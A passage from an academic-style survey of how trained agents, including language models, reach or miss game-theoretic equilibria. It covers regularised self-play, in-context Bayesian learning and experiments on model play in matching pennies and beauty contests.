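Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) measured that distance directly in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five two-player zero-sum games: a version of liar's dice, two versions of tic-tac-toe and two of Hex on a small board. In the tic-tac-toe and Hex games, players can't see each other's moves. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information states, far more than the poker games on which researchers usually report exploitability.

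They compared seven training methods. Three were generic policy gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method) and a variant of PPO. The others were R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and ESCHER, a neural method based on counterfactual regret minimisation. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds each. This came to 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

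The generic policy gradient methods did about as well as one another, and none of the other methods outperformed them. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes matched the policy gradients but usually did worse. PSRO was uncompetitive in most games, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in all of them.

The result seems to conflict with an earlier experiment by Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, in which PPO did not reliably become less exploitable with training. But they tuned the penalty and step size for magnetic mirror descent and left PPO at its default settings. Rudolph and colleagues started all three policy gradient methods from the larger entropy bonus that had worked for magnetic mirror descent. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, so with a large enough bonus it has close counterparts to both of magnetic mirror descent's penalties. Rudolph and colleagues' experiment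 therefore does not show that policy gradient methods without penalties avoid cycling.

Rudolph and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version of each rival approach, and longer training might change the order. They had also predicted the outcome, so they published all their settings and code for others to check. Still, their results show that an ordinary training method, suitably tuned, can produce a final policy with low exploitability in games of this kind. This weakens the objection that developers must deploy an average policy or a population to get near equilibrium in such games.

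### What the reference decides

Many zero-sum games have a range of Nash equilibria, and the reference policy influences which one training finds. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this in small games where all the equilibria are known. In Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck, the first player's equilibrium strategies include bluffing with the lowest card at any probability from 0 to 1/3. Starting R-NaD from a uniform reference policy led to a bluffing rate of 0.183, close to the rate of 0.201 in the highest-entropy equilibrium.

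When the reference instead started at a chosen equilibrium, training led to that equilibrium, with an average error of 0.007 across five games. The outcome depended on the reference rather than the policy's starting point. However, when Leal fixed the reference at a non-equilibrium policy, the players' combined gain from switching ranged from 0.08 to 0.25.

All the equilibria of such a game do equally well against a best-responding opponent, so the choice among them doesn't change what a player can guarantee, but it does affect how the player behaves and how much it earns against weaker opponents. An economist who knows only the game can predict the value of playing it, but must also know the reference to predict how often the agent will bluff.

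The reference also matters when developers train on a fixed set of records instead of simulated play. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) analyses a method that estimates payoffs from n recorded rounds and then solves the penalized game. It proves that the gap to the penalized equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier guarantees. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to games with several steps.

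Earlier methods lowered the estimated value of actions that were rare in the records, so that a lucky outcome wouldn't mislead the learner. Chen and colleagues explain that a KL penalty has a similar effect. The penalized response multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows with its estimated payoff, so an action whose reference probability is near zero stays rare unless its estimated payoff is very high.

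These guarantees still require data on what happens when both players follow the equilibrium and when either player alone departs from it. If two businesses never undercut each other, their sales records can't show what undercutting would earn. Zhang and colleagues also count only deviations to actions that the reference uses, so a policy can have no gap by their measure and still be exploitable by an action that the reference excludes.

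Developers can also use a model of human play as the reference. Jacob and colleagues' 2022 method, piKL, starts from a policy that imitates people and searches for better actions, with a KL penalty for moving away from that policy. According to Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, piKL was meant to predict human play more accurately than imitation alone, and its average policy converges to a penalized equilibrium. Meta's researchers used this kind of planning in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players negotiate alliances. A human reference is useful there because an agent that ignored human conventions would be a poor ally, even if its policy were part of some equilibrium.

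### Training device, human error and language-model tuning

When the penalty is only a training device to stop the cycling, the developer wants an equilibrium of the original game. Reducing α or moving the reference is then an improvement because it removes a distortion.

When quantal response equilibrium is used to model human error, α is part of the prediction. Researchers estimate it from behaviour, for example in asymmetric versions of matching pennies, where quantal response and Nash equilibrium predict different frequencies. Reducing α to zero would discard the mistakes that the theory is meant to describe. A trained network that satisfies the same equation does not necessarily make mistakes as people do, because the developer chose its α.

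Language-model developers add a KL penalty for another reason. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the grader imitates human ratings, the penalty keeps the model close to what it was before this stage of training. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the optimal probability of y is proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)/α). This has the form of a quantal response, but r is fixed and no other player responds to the model's choices, so the result is a soft optimum for a single decision-maker rather than an equilibrium.

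Nash learning from human feedback does involve a second player. As Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, two policies each answer the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its answer. Each also pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference. The game has a unique equilibrium in which both use the same policy π\*, with

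π\*(y) proportional to ρ(y) exp(P(y, π\*)/α),

where P(y, π\*) is the probability that the judge prefers y to an answer drawn from π\*. A developer can find it by training one network against itself.

The two methods can produce different models from the same preferences. Suppose that two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Let the reference give the three answers probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and set α to 0.1. A scoring network trained on equal numbers of each comparison would score all three equally, so tuning would leave the reference probabilities unchanged. At the game's equilibrium, the probabilities are about 63%, 7% and 30%, because C does well against an opponent that often answers A.

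Even this equilibrium concerns a contest in which a judge compares answers. It doesn't imply that the same model will play an equilibrium when it sets ink prices, where its payoff depends on a rival's price and there is no judge. An economist could use Nash learning from human feedback to explain why a model gives popular answers, but not to predict its prices.

### What is lost in general-sum games

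Outside zero-sum games, the payoffs may push the players away from an equilibrium faster than a weak penalty pulls them back. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues rely on monotonicity, a property that rules this out but that general-sum games often lack. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, describe convergence in games with many players and changing situations as poorly understood, except in special classes such as potential games.

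A strong enough penalty can restore convergence, but the outcome may be bad. In the driving game, where each driver earns 1 if both keep to the same side, an entropy bonus with α of 0.5 or more leaves only one equilibrium, in which both drivers choose sides at random and crash half the time. With α below 0.5, equilibria near "both left" and "both right" reappear, and separate training runs may settle on different ones.

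A shared reference can help agents coordinate. If both drivers' references keep left 90% of the time and α is 0.5, then in the only equilibrium each driver keeps left about 98% of the time. But if α falls to 0.1, there is another equilibrium in which both almost always keep right. The reference then no longer guarantees that the drivers will keep left, though it may still make that more likely.

The reference policy can also keep agents far from the Nash equilibrium when that equilibrium is unique. In the one-day game between the two ink shops, the low price always earns 4 more than the high price. With an entropy bonus and α at 1, each agent posts the high price only 1.8% of the time. If the reference policy instead comes from shops that post the high price 99% of the time, each agent posts it 64% of the time. Each shop then earns about 8.6 a day, compared with 6 at the Nash equilibrium,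 although either could gain another 2.6 by always posting the low price. The penalty alone keeps training from reaching the Nash equilibrium, so prices stay high without any agreement or threat of retaliation.

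## The view that frozen agents learn during play

A pricing agent that is far from equilibrium when training ends might still move closer to it in the market, if it responds to what happens there. Its frozen weights determine how it responds to the history in its context, and that way of responding can itself be a learning rule. On this view, the classical results apply to the agent's behaviour during play.

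### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

The learning rules in the classical theorems are also fixed. A player who uses multiplicative weights applies the same formula in every round, and only the payoff totals in the formula change. Likewise, a network with weights w gives action a the probability

π(a | h(t); w),

where h(t) is the history before round t. These probabilities can change every day while w stays constant. If the network in an ink shop's agent happened to carry out the multiplicative weights rule on past prices, the rule's bound on regret would apply to the shop.

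Researchers call adjustment of this kind in-context learning. A language model often does a task better when its context includes several examples, even though its weights haven't changed. Developers can also train networks to learn in this way. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against a wide mix of opponents. The networks had no label identifying the opponent, so they had to infer its strategy from its moves. The trained networks adapted within a game.

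Because a context window eventually fills up, many deployed agents also keep a memory file, writing notes in it during one session and reading them at the start of the next. The frozen network and the changing file together form a learning rule that can run for much longer than one session.

How much such an agent can learn depends on what it writes down. Multiplicative weights needs only one running total per action, so an agent could run it in the ink market for years with a file of two numbers. A note that the rival is "aggressive" would be much less useful, because it doesn't record whether the rival cuts prices first or only retaliates.

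### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Pretraining gives one reason to expect in-context learning. Suppose that a hidden source θ produced each training text, where θ might stand for a topic, an author or a player's strategy. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss then gives the next token the probability

Σ p(θ | text so far) × p(next token | θ, text so far), summing over all θ.

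The first factor is each source's probability after updating by Bayes' rule. A network whose loss is close to the minimum must therefore predict much as a Bayesian would, at least on texts like those in its training data.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites several works that support this reading. Xie and colleagues argued for it in 2021, and Wakayama and Suzuki proved a version in 2025 for networks trained on many related tasks. According to Kang, the evidence concerns repeated, stationary environments. Learning may be harder in a market where the rival is also adapting.

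For example, suppose an ink shop's agent thinks that its rival either copies the shop's previous price or tosses a coin, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. The coin hypothesis gives each observed price a probability of 1/2, so after n days on which the rival's price fits copying, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + 2^(−n)).

After five days this is 97%. The agent now expects the rival to match any price cut, and no weight has changed.

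### Rational learning and the grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which players who learn in this way reach equilibrium. Each player in an infinitely repeated game knows their own payoffs and starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might use for the whole game. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose strategies that maximize their expected discounted payoffs. The main condition is that each belief contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

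A grain is enough for prediction because it limits how often the player can forecast badly. Suppose that the rival's strategy is deterministic and that the player's belief gives it a probability of 1/1,000. The probability of the rival's actual sequence of actions under that belief then stays at or above 1/1,000, however long the game lasts. That probability is the product of the daily forecasts. Ten forecasts that each gave the actual action a probability of 1/2 or less would bring the product down to 1/1,024 or lower, so the player can make at most nine such forecasts. If the rival randomizes, the forecasts approach the rival's true probabilities instead.

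Players who predict each other almost correctly and respond optimally to their predictions are close to playing an equilibrium. They predict whole strategies, including how the others will react, so unlike players who follow simple no-regret rules, they consider how their actions will affect what the others do later. The theory therefore suits two ink shops that meet every morning better than the no-regret theorems do.

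The survey article *Belief Learning* explains that play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game, which need not be the equilibrium of a single round. In the repeated ink game, high prices can also be an equilibrium if each shop values tomorrow's profit at least half as much as today's. Patient shops have many other equilibria, so knowing only that they will reach an equilibrium tells an economist little about prices. Forecasts also become accurate only for what actually happens, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

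The survey also points out that in any uncoupled version of this theory, where players form their beliefs without regard to each other's payoffs, there are games in which they fail to learn to predict each other. A grain of truth therefore amounts to substantial knowledge about the other players, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't explain where players get it.

### Nachbar's objection

A player can't get a grain of truth just by considering every possible strategy. Whatever the player believes, an opponent could always take the action that the player considers less likely, and the player would never learn to predict that opponent. Useful beliefs must therefore concentrate on a smaller set of strategies.

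Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this causes trouble in many games. If the players' beliefs are diverse enough in a certain sense, each player ends up choosing a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalized the result. For a large class of games, no beliefs allow a set of strategies to have all three of these properties:

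- **Learnability.** If the players use strategies from the set, they learn to predict each other's play.
- **Diversity.** If the set contains a strategy, it also contains certain variations on it.
- **Consistency.** The set contains a best response to each player's belief.

Fictitious play is an example of the conflict. It is equivalent to a Bayesian belief that the opponent draws every action from the same unknown probabilities. The set of such strategies is learnable and diverse, but each player responds to a changing estimate of those probabilities, so neither uses a strategy from the set. As Nachbar put it in a 2003 draft, it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other. Longer memory doesn't solve the problem, because if each player believes that the other's strategy depends only on the last k rounds, a best response needs more than k rounds of memory.

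The proof constructs an "evil twin" for each strategy. In the driving game, the twin of any deterministic strategy always picks the opposite side from that strategy. A driver who learned to predict the twin would want to change strategy. A diverse set contains a twin for each of its strategies, so no strategy in the set is a best response to every strategy that the driver is supposed to be able to learn to predict.

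### Learning only what optimal players do

The evil twin crashes every day too, so no driver who wanted to earn anything would behave that way. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players therefore only need to learn to predict the play that results when both choose approximately optimal strategies.

Whether this helps depends on the game. The table compares the lowest payoff an opponent can hold a player to, using a mixed strategy if necessary, with the payoff the player can guarantee by playing a single known action.

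| Game | Lowest payoff the opponent can impose | Best known action against a hostile opponent | Best known action against an opponent who best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Driving game | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ink shops, one day | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Nachbar's theorem applies to games where the second number is lower than the first for every player, however patient the players are. Matching pennies and the driving game meet this condition, but the ink shops' game does not, because the low price is always best. Norman uses the name MM\* games for those where the third number is lower than the first for every player, which include matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but not the driving game. In MM\* games, Norman's weaker requirement still leads to a contradiction if the players are not too patient.

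Norman also proved that players whose strategies remain approximately optimal, and who learn to predict the resulting play, approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Norman's example, two players of a game like the driving game know a limit on how many past rounds the other's strategy can depend on. They start with a uniform belief over all strategies within that limit. One strategy that does well is to repeat the same side after a safe day and choose at random after a crash. If both drivers do this, they first choose the same side on the second day, on average, and stay there. Norman's argument fails if the players don't know the limit.

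Games like matching pennies remain difficult for this view. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found simple games with uncertain payoffs in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to a Nash equilibrium. If payoffs vary slightly from player to player, hardly anyone is exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so a rational player nearly always has one best action. An opponent who learned to predict that action would exploit it, and the player would then have a reason to switch. Bayesian learning during play therefore has its weakest support in games of pure conflict, which are also the games where self-play training is best supported.

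### Kang's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose the best response to their beliefs. Kang argues that this is a poor description of language models, because they choose at random among possible outputs and their actions often don't fit their stated beliefs. The theorem instead concerns agents that do the following:

1. Use the history to update the probability of each strategy that the opponent might be using.
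2. Draw one of those strategies at random, according to the updated probabilities.
3. Choose a plan for the rest of the game that would be a best response if the opponent were using the strategy drawn.

When payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that acts on a single hypothesis loses at most the probability that two independent draws from its belief would differ. After five days in the example of the copying rival, the agent gives the two hypotheses probabilities of 97% and 3%, and two draws differ about 5.9% of the time. The ink shops' payoffs span 12 units, so the agent loses at most about 0.71 a day compared with the best response to its full belief.

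Kang's result for these agents assumes that all of them see every past action, and it rests on four further assumptions:

- The game is not an MM\* game, so it can't be matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of strategies for its opponents, and the menu includes the strategies they are actually using.
- As the game goes on, each agent becomes almost certain of the opponents' actual strategies, or of others that would make every plan for the rest of the game equally profitable.
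- The agents carry out the plans that they choose.

Under these assumptions, play almost surely eventually gets and stays close to what some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game would produce. Kang extends the result to agents that initially don't know their own payoffs, provided the true payoffs are also on a finite menu.

The third step requires agents to plan over the whole future. Kang also analyses agents that predict only the opponent's next action and choose the action with the highest expected payoff in that round. Under similar assumptions, these agents eventually play an approximate equilibrium of the one-round game.

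In the ink market, the price can depend on how far ahead the agents plan. An agent that looks only one day ahead posts a low price, whatever it predicts. An agent that looks further ahead and believes its rival copies prices will post a high one, as long as it values tomorrow's profit at least half as much as today's. Two shops could therefore earn 6 or 10 a day depending on their agents' planning horizon, even if the agents predict equally well.

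In another short-sighted version, each agent predicts the opponent's most likely next action and responds to that alone. Kang proves that play reaches an exact equilibrium of the one-round game if every agent uses this rule and learns to predict the others. But two such agents cannot both learn to predict each other in matching pennies. If both predicted correctly, player 1 would match the coins and player 2 would make them differ in the same round. The assumption that agents learn to predict each other therefore excludes some games.

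### Agents that model each other

Kang avoids Nachbar's theorem in the same way as Norman, by requiring accurate learning only along the actual path of play. But the assumption that the menu includes the opponent's actual strategy is hard to satisfy when the opponent is learning too.

Suppose two drivers each follow Kang's three steps with a menu of two hypotheses, "the other always keeps left" and "the other always keeps right", and give each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Half the time they draw the same hypothesis, keep to the same side and stay there forever. Otherwise, one goes left, the other goes right and they crash. Each concludes that the other always keeps to the side just observed, so both switch and crash again the next day. After two days, the evidence has refuted both hypotheses for both drivers. Neither driver was using a strategy on the menu, because each was following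 a learning rule.

The drivers could add that learning rule to their menus, but a driver with a larger menu follows a different rule, which would need to be on the menu as well. This is the grain of truth problem, which is to find a set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same set. The grain of truth condition would hold if each driver repeated a side after a safe day, chose at random after a crash, and expected the other to do the same. But their beliefs would then match before they had learned anything. Norman describes the grain of truth as a weaker form of the coordination in beliefs that Nash equilibrium requires.

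Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published a general solution in 2016 that uses an oracle, a hypothetical device that reports how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle. If two programs playing matching pennies each asked what the other would do, any definite answer would prove false once both had acted on it. The oracle therefore answers at random in borderline cases, with probabilities that make its answers consistent. The set of strategies that programs can carry out with the oracle's help includes every computable strategy, as well as strategies that are optimal given beliefs about that same set.

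They also proved that agents which sample a hypothesis, act on it for a while and then sample again converge to approximate Nash equilibria, even if they start out not knowing the game. This is close to the behaviour that Kang attributes to language models. But computers can only approximate the oracle. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests another possible solution, infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which hypotheses need not describe all of an agent's surroundings. An agent might then learn something true about its opponent even if none of its hypotheses describes the opponent's full strategy.

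Agents that model each other may also settle on something other than a Nash equilibrium. In one training method that Weis and colleagues used, a network predicts the agent's own actions along with everything else, and the agent evaluates each action by simulating what the network predicts will follow. Its own action can then serve as evidence about what a similar agent will do. In 2025 Meulemans and colleagues introduced subjective embedded equilibrium for agents like this. Roughly, each agent does what is best according to its own model, and the models correctly predict the resulting play.

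Suppose an agent in the one-day ink game expects its rival to post the same price with probability p, whichever price the agent posts. It then expects to earn 2 + 8p from the high price and 14 − 8p from the low one, so it posts high if p is above 3/4. If both agents reason this way with p above 3/4, both post high, and their predictions come true every day. Each could earn 14 by posting low while the other posts high, but neither ever tries it. Learning during play would then produce accurate forecasts and stable prices, but not the Nash equilibrium of the one-day game.

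### Which assumptions deployed agents could meet

Some of Kang's assumptions are realistic for the ink market. The agents can see each other's prices and choose from a finite list, and the one-day game is not an MM\* game. Freezing the weights also helps, because Kalai and Lehrer's players learn about a strategy that is fixed for the whole game, including how it responds to every possible history. A frozen agent has such a strategy as long as nobody changes its instructions or tools. If a vendor retrained the agent every month, the rival would also have to predict the vendor's decisions.

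The grain of truth is harder to verify. Kang interprets it as a requirement that the agent's predictions never rule out anything that can happen. To meet it, the agent needs a hypothesis that fits the rival's behaviour over the long run. A language model usually gives every possible next token some positive probability, but that isn't enough. An agent that always expects its rival to choose each price by tossing a coin doesn't rule out any finite sequence of prices, yet it will never learn that the rival always posts high.

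Choosing a best response is also difficult. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, discuss finite automata, simple machines with fixed memory. Every strategy that an automaton can carry out has a best response that an automaton can also carry out, but an automaton may be unable to find it. In Kang's experiments, the language model only chose a hypothesis from a list, and a separate procedure simulated candidate strategies and selected the most profitable. An agent without such a procedure would have to do that planning itself.

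The theorem also doesn't limit how long the agent may take to predict its rival accurately. Suppose the rival's actual strategy is deterministic and the menu gives it a probability of one in a million. The agent can then give the rival's actual price a probability of 1/2 or less on at most 19 days, but those days could come at any time. A rival that posts a high price for 300 days and then starts a price war may look exactly like a peaceful one until the war begins.

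The theorem explains how agents with different initial beliefs can reach an equilibrium without anyone coordinating them. It also shows that agents don't need to choose the exact best response every day. But it assumes that the agents already have a suitable menu, update it correctly and can work out a good plan, which is most of the competence they need. They must acquire these abilities before play begins. Weis and colleagues' networks acquired theirs by training against many kinds of opponent. A language model that has never trained against a rival seller may instead get its hypotheses about rivals from what people have written about competition.

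## The view that language models copy human strategic behaviour

If a language model gets its ideas about rivals from what people have written, it may get its own choices from the same source. On this view, any equilibrium in the model's play appears because pretraining copied what human players learned or game theorists worked out, not because the model learned from its own experience as a player.

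### What pretraining fits

Let h be a description of a game and of everything that has happened in it so far. Let p(a | h) be the share of human texts in which action a comes next, and q(a | h) the probability that the model gives to a. The average pretraining loss in that situation is

−Σ p(a | h) ln q(a | h) = −Σ p(a | h) ln p(a | h) + KL(p, q).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p. The model with the lowest loss therefore chooses each action as often as people do in the texts. Payoffs aren't in the formula, so they affect the model only through what people wrote. If the sellers in such texts posted the high price on 70% of days, a perfectly trained model would post it 70% of the time, even though an ink shop always earns 4 more by posting the low price.

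Even if everyone in the texts played an equilibrium, a blend of their strategies might not be one. Suppose that 70% of driving stories take place in countries that drive on the right and 30% in countries that drive on the left. A model that can't tell which country it is in would keep right 70% of the time, although every driver in the stories always keeps to one side. Two copies of the model would crash 42% of the time when they met, and either would do better by always keeping right.

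The training texts also mix records of people playing games with writing about games. A worked exercise on the prisoner's dilemma usually ends in betrayal, while a story about two loyal friends may not. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the published solution in well-known games, so they don't show the deviations caused by people's inability to do the full calculation. In unfamiliar games, Teo expects models to deviate too, but in different ways from people. Early models didn't always choose the published solution even in famous games. Teo cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

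A model that copies how people play games should share their mistakes. People often respond to their own payoffs where equilibrium requires them not to, and many reason only a step or two ahead. A model that copies textbooks should avoid both mistakes in games it recognises. Either kind of copying should make the model's choices sensitive to how a game is worded, because what people write depends on the words that came before, whereas an equilibrium depends only on the payoffs.

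### Asymmetric matching pennies

In 2001, Goeree and Holt tested for the first mistake with a lopsided version of matching pennies. In the version below, Row wants to match Column, and a multiplier k sets Row's prize for matching on Top and Left.

| Prizes in dollars | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | 10k, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row: Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

If Row chooses Top with probability x, Column expects 20 − 10x from Left and 10 + 10x from Right. Column is willing to mix only if x = 1/2, whatever k is. Row is willing to mix only if Column chooses Left with probability 1/k. Raising k, and with it Row's prize, should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's. But when Goeree and Holt used the payoff ratios for k = 8, 96% of their human Row players chose Top.

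In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave the game to six models with k at 2, 4 and 8. Three were open-weight models, which Foster tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer. The other three were commercial models, none of them its maker's strongest, and they always reasoned first. Each decision took place in a new conversation about a one-time game against "another participant". Foster also varied the letters that named the actions, their order and the size of the prizes. The table gives the results for k = 8, in percent. The randomiser is a tool that returns a random number.

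| Model | Top, immediate answer | Top, reasoning | Top, reasoning with randomiser | Left, reasoning | Left, reasoning with randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.3 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.2 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 55.4 | 96.9 | 52.8 | 46.9 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 95.0 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 10.6 |
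| GPT-6 Luna | – | 97.5 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 98.9 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

With reasoning, all six models chose Top about as often as Goeree and Holt's subjects. At k = 4, five of them already chose Top at least 97% of the time, and Gemini 64% of the time. At k = 2, where the game favours neither action, the models nearly always chose whichever action came first in the prompt. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so overall they chose Top about half the time.

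Qwen and Gemma made the human choice even after working out the equilibrium in their written reasoning. Foster read a random sample of replies from k = 4 and k = 8. In all 28 from Qwen and Gemma, the model derived the equilibrium correctly and then chose a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that a player in equilibrium would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. In five of its six replies as Row, Qwen treated Left and Right as equally likely. Under that assumption, with k = 8 and the prizes above, Top earns $45 on average and Bottom earns $15.

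Gemini may sometimes have recognised the experiment, since it named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row at k = 4 and 27% at k = 8. The other models almost never named either researcher.

The immediate answers fit poorly with the view that models copy how people play. These answers are the closest thing in the experiment to plain next-word prediction, so a habit copied from human players should show up in them. Gemma's immediate answers chose Top much more often as Row's prize rose. For Qwen and Nemotron, the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the human-like response appeared only when they reasoned. These two models may have copied how people argue about such games rather than how people play them.

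### Choosing at random

A model whose probabilities matched human frequencies could play a mixed strategy just by sampling its replies. Foster tested this without an opponent by telling the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned, four of them chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 if it had followed the instruction. Foster contrasts this with the human tendency to match probabilities.

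Seeing their own earlier choices didn't help the models randomise. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who knew the last choice could usually predict the next. Gemma chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-decision sequences, whereas a fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of them.

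The randomiser cut the average error in this task from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce. In the game, the models could decide whether to use it. Haiku used it nearly every time, Nemotron in 94% of decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, and Luna in 85%. These three models almost stopped responding to Row's prize. Gemma used the randomiser in only 7% of those decisions and kept choosing Top.

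Haiku, Nemotron and Luna seem to have resembled human players largely because they couldn't carry out a mixed strategy. But offering them a randomiser may also have given them the idea of mixing, since the other prompts didn't mention one.

Without the tool, an opponent who had studied half of a model's replies could earn 16% to 56% more than the equilibrium payoff when playing against the other half. With the tool, the gain was 4% to 14% against four of the models and not statistically distinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna.

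### Own-payoff effects without copying

An agent could favour Top without having read any human text. *ElementaryNet* (D'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) describes several simple rules that help predict human choices, some of which use only the player's own payoffs. One picks the action with the largest possible payoff, which is Top whenever k is above 2. Another minimises the player's maximum regret, meaning the most they could lose by not choosing the other action. At k = 8, this is $10 for Top and $70 for Bottom, so this rule also picks Top. Qwen's replies sometimes cited this comparison.

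Self-play with an entropy bonus can have the same effect. If payoffs are measured in units of the $10 base prize and α is 1, Row chooses Top 50% of the time at k = 2 and 84% at k = 8 in the quantal response equilibrium. Two networks trained from random weights, only against each other, could therefore show an own-payoff effect. Such an effect is evidence against exact Nash play, but it doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

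Sensitivity to wording is harder to reconcile with equilibrium learning. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) used a bluffing game in which each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to hold that number or a higher one, and can challenge the opponent's claim. Describing the game differently raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 66%, but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. A bluffing rate fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium the researchers tried. One would expect this from models that respond to text, but it doesn't show that they respond as humans would.

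### More capable models and human play

In the beauty contest, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should name about 33. A player who expects everyone else to name 33 should name about 22, and so on down to the equilibrium, where everyone names 0. Nagel's subjects averaged 37 in 1995, and *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports almost the same average for new subjects.

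In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues put each of five models in the place of one of Nagel's subjects. The models' average guesses ranged from 3 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22 for GPT-4o mini. Among Llama models of different sizes, the average guess fell from 53 with 1 billion parameters to 34 with 70 billion and 18 with 405 billion. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that two older models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both named 50 in a three-player version.

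Larger models usually fit human text better, so if they copied human players, their guesses should settle near the human average of 37. Instead, the guesses kept falling past that average as model size increased. This fits both Teo's textbook version of copying and better reasoning in larger models. The larger models wouldn't necessarily win more often. If the other 17 players average 37, the winning guess is about 24, so GPT-4o mini's 22 would beat Llama's 3.

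The two-player version is more revealing because the lower number always wins, so naming 0 can never lose, whoever the opponent is. Yet when Alekseenko and colleagues described the opponent as a first-year student, the five models' average guesses were between 19 and 26. One GPT-4o mini reply went from 50 to 33 to 22, repeating the familiar many-player argument, which doesn't apply to two players.

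Llama 4 Maverick's average guess dropped from 19 against students to 1 against an opponent from the audience of an academic conference on decision-making, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's dropped from 23 to 6. The prompt also told the model that it had the same skills and education as its opponent. Real conference audiences name lower numbers than real students, so the models changed their guesses as a good predictor of human guesses would, whereas a player who had learned the game would have named 0 against both opponents.

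Models also do worse when no single action is an equilibrium. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports Colonel Blotto tournaments in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by sending more trips there than the opponent. Humans took every top-ten place, even when models submitted as many entries as people. The models' entries were simpler and more stereotyped. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes more broadly that more capable models play more deterministically, which helps when the equilibrium is a single action and hurts when it is a mix.

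### What later training changes

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether training after pretraining weakens the link to human behaviour. They compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each consisting of a pretrained model and a version with further training. They measured how well each model's probabilities matched 10,050 decisions people had made in repeated games such as bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma; the models did not play the games themselves. The pretrained model matched the human decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

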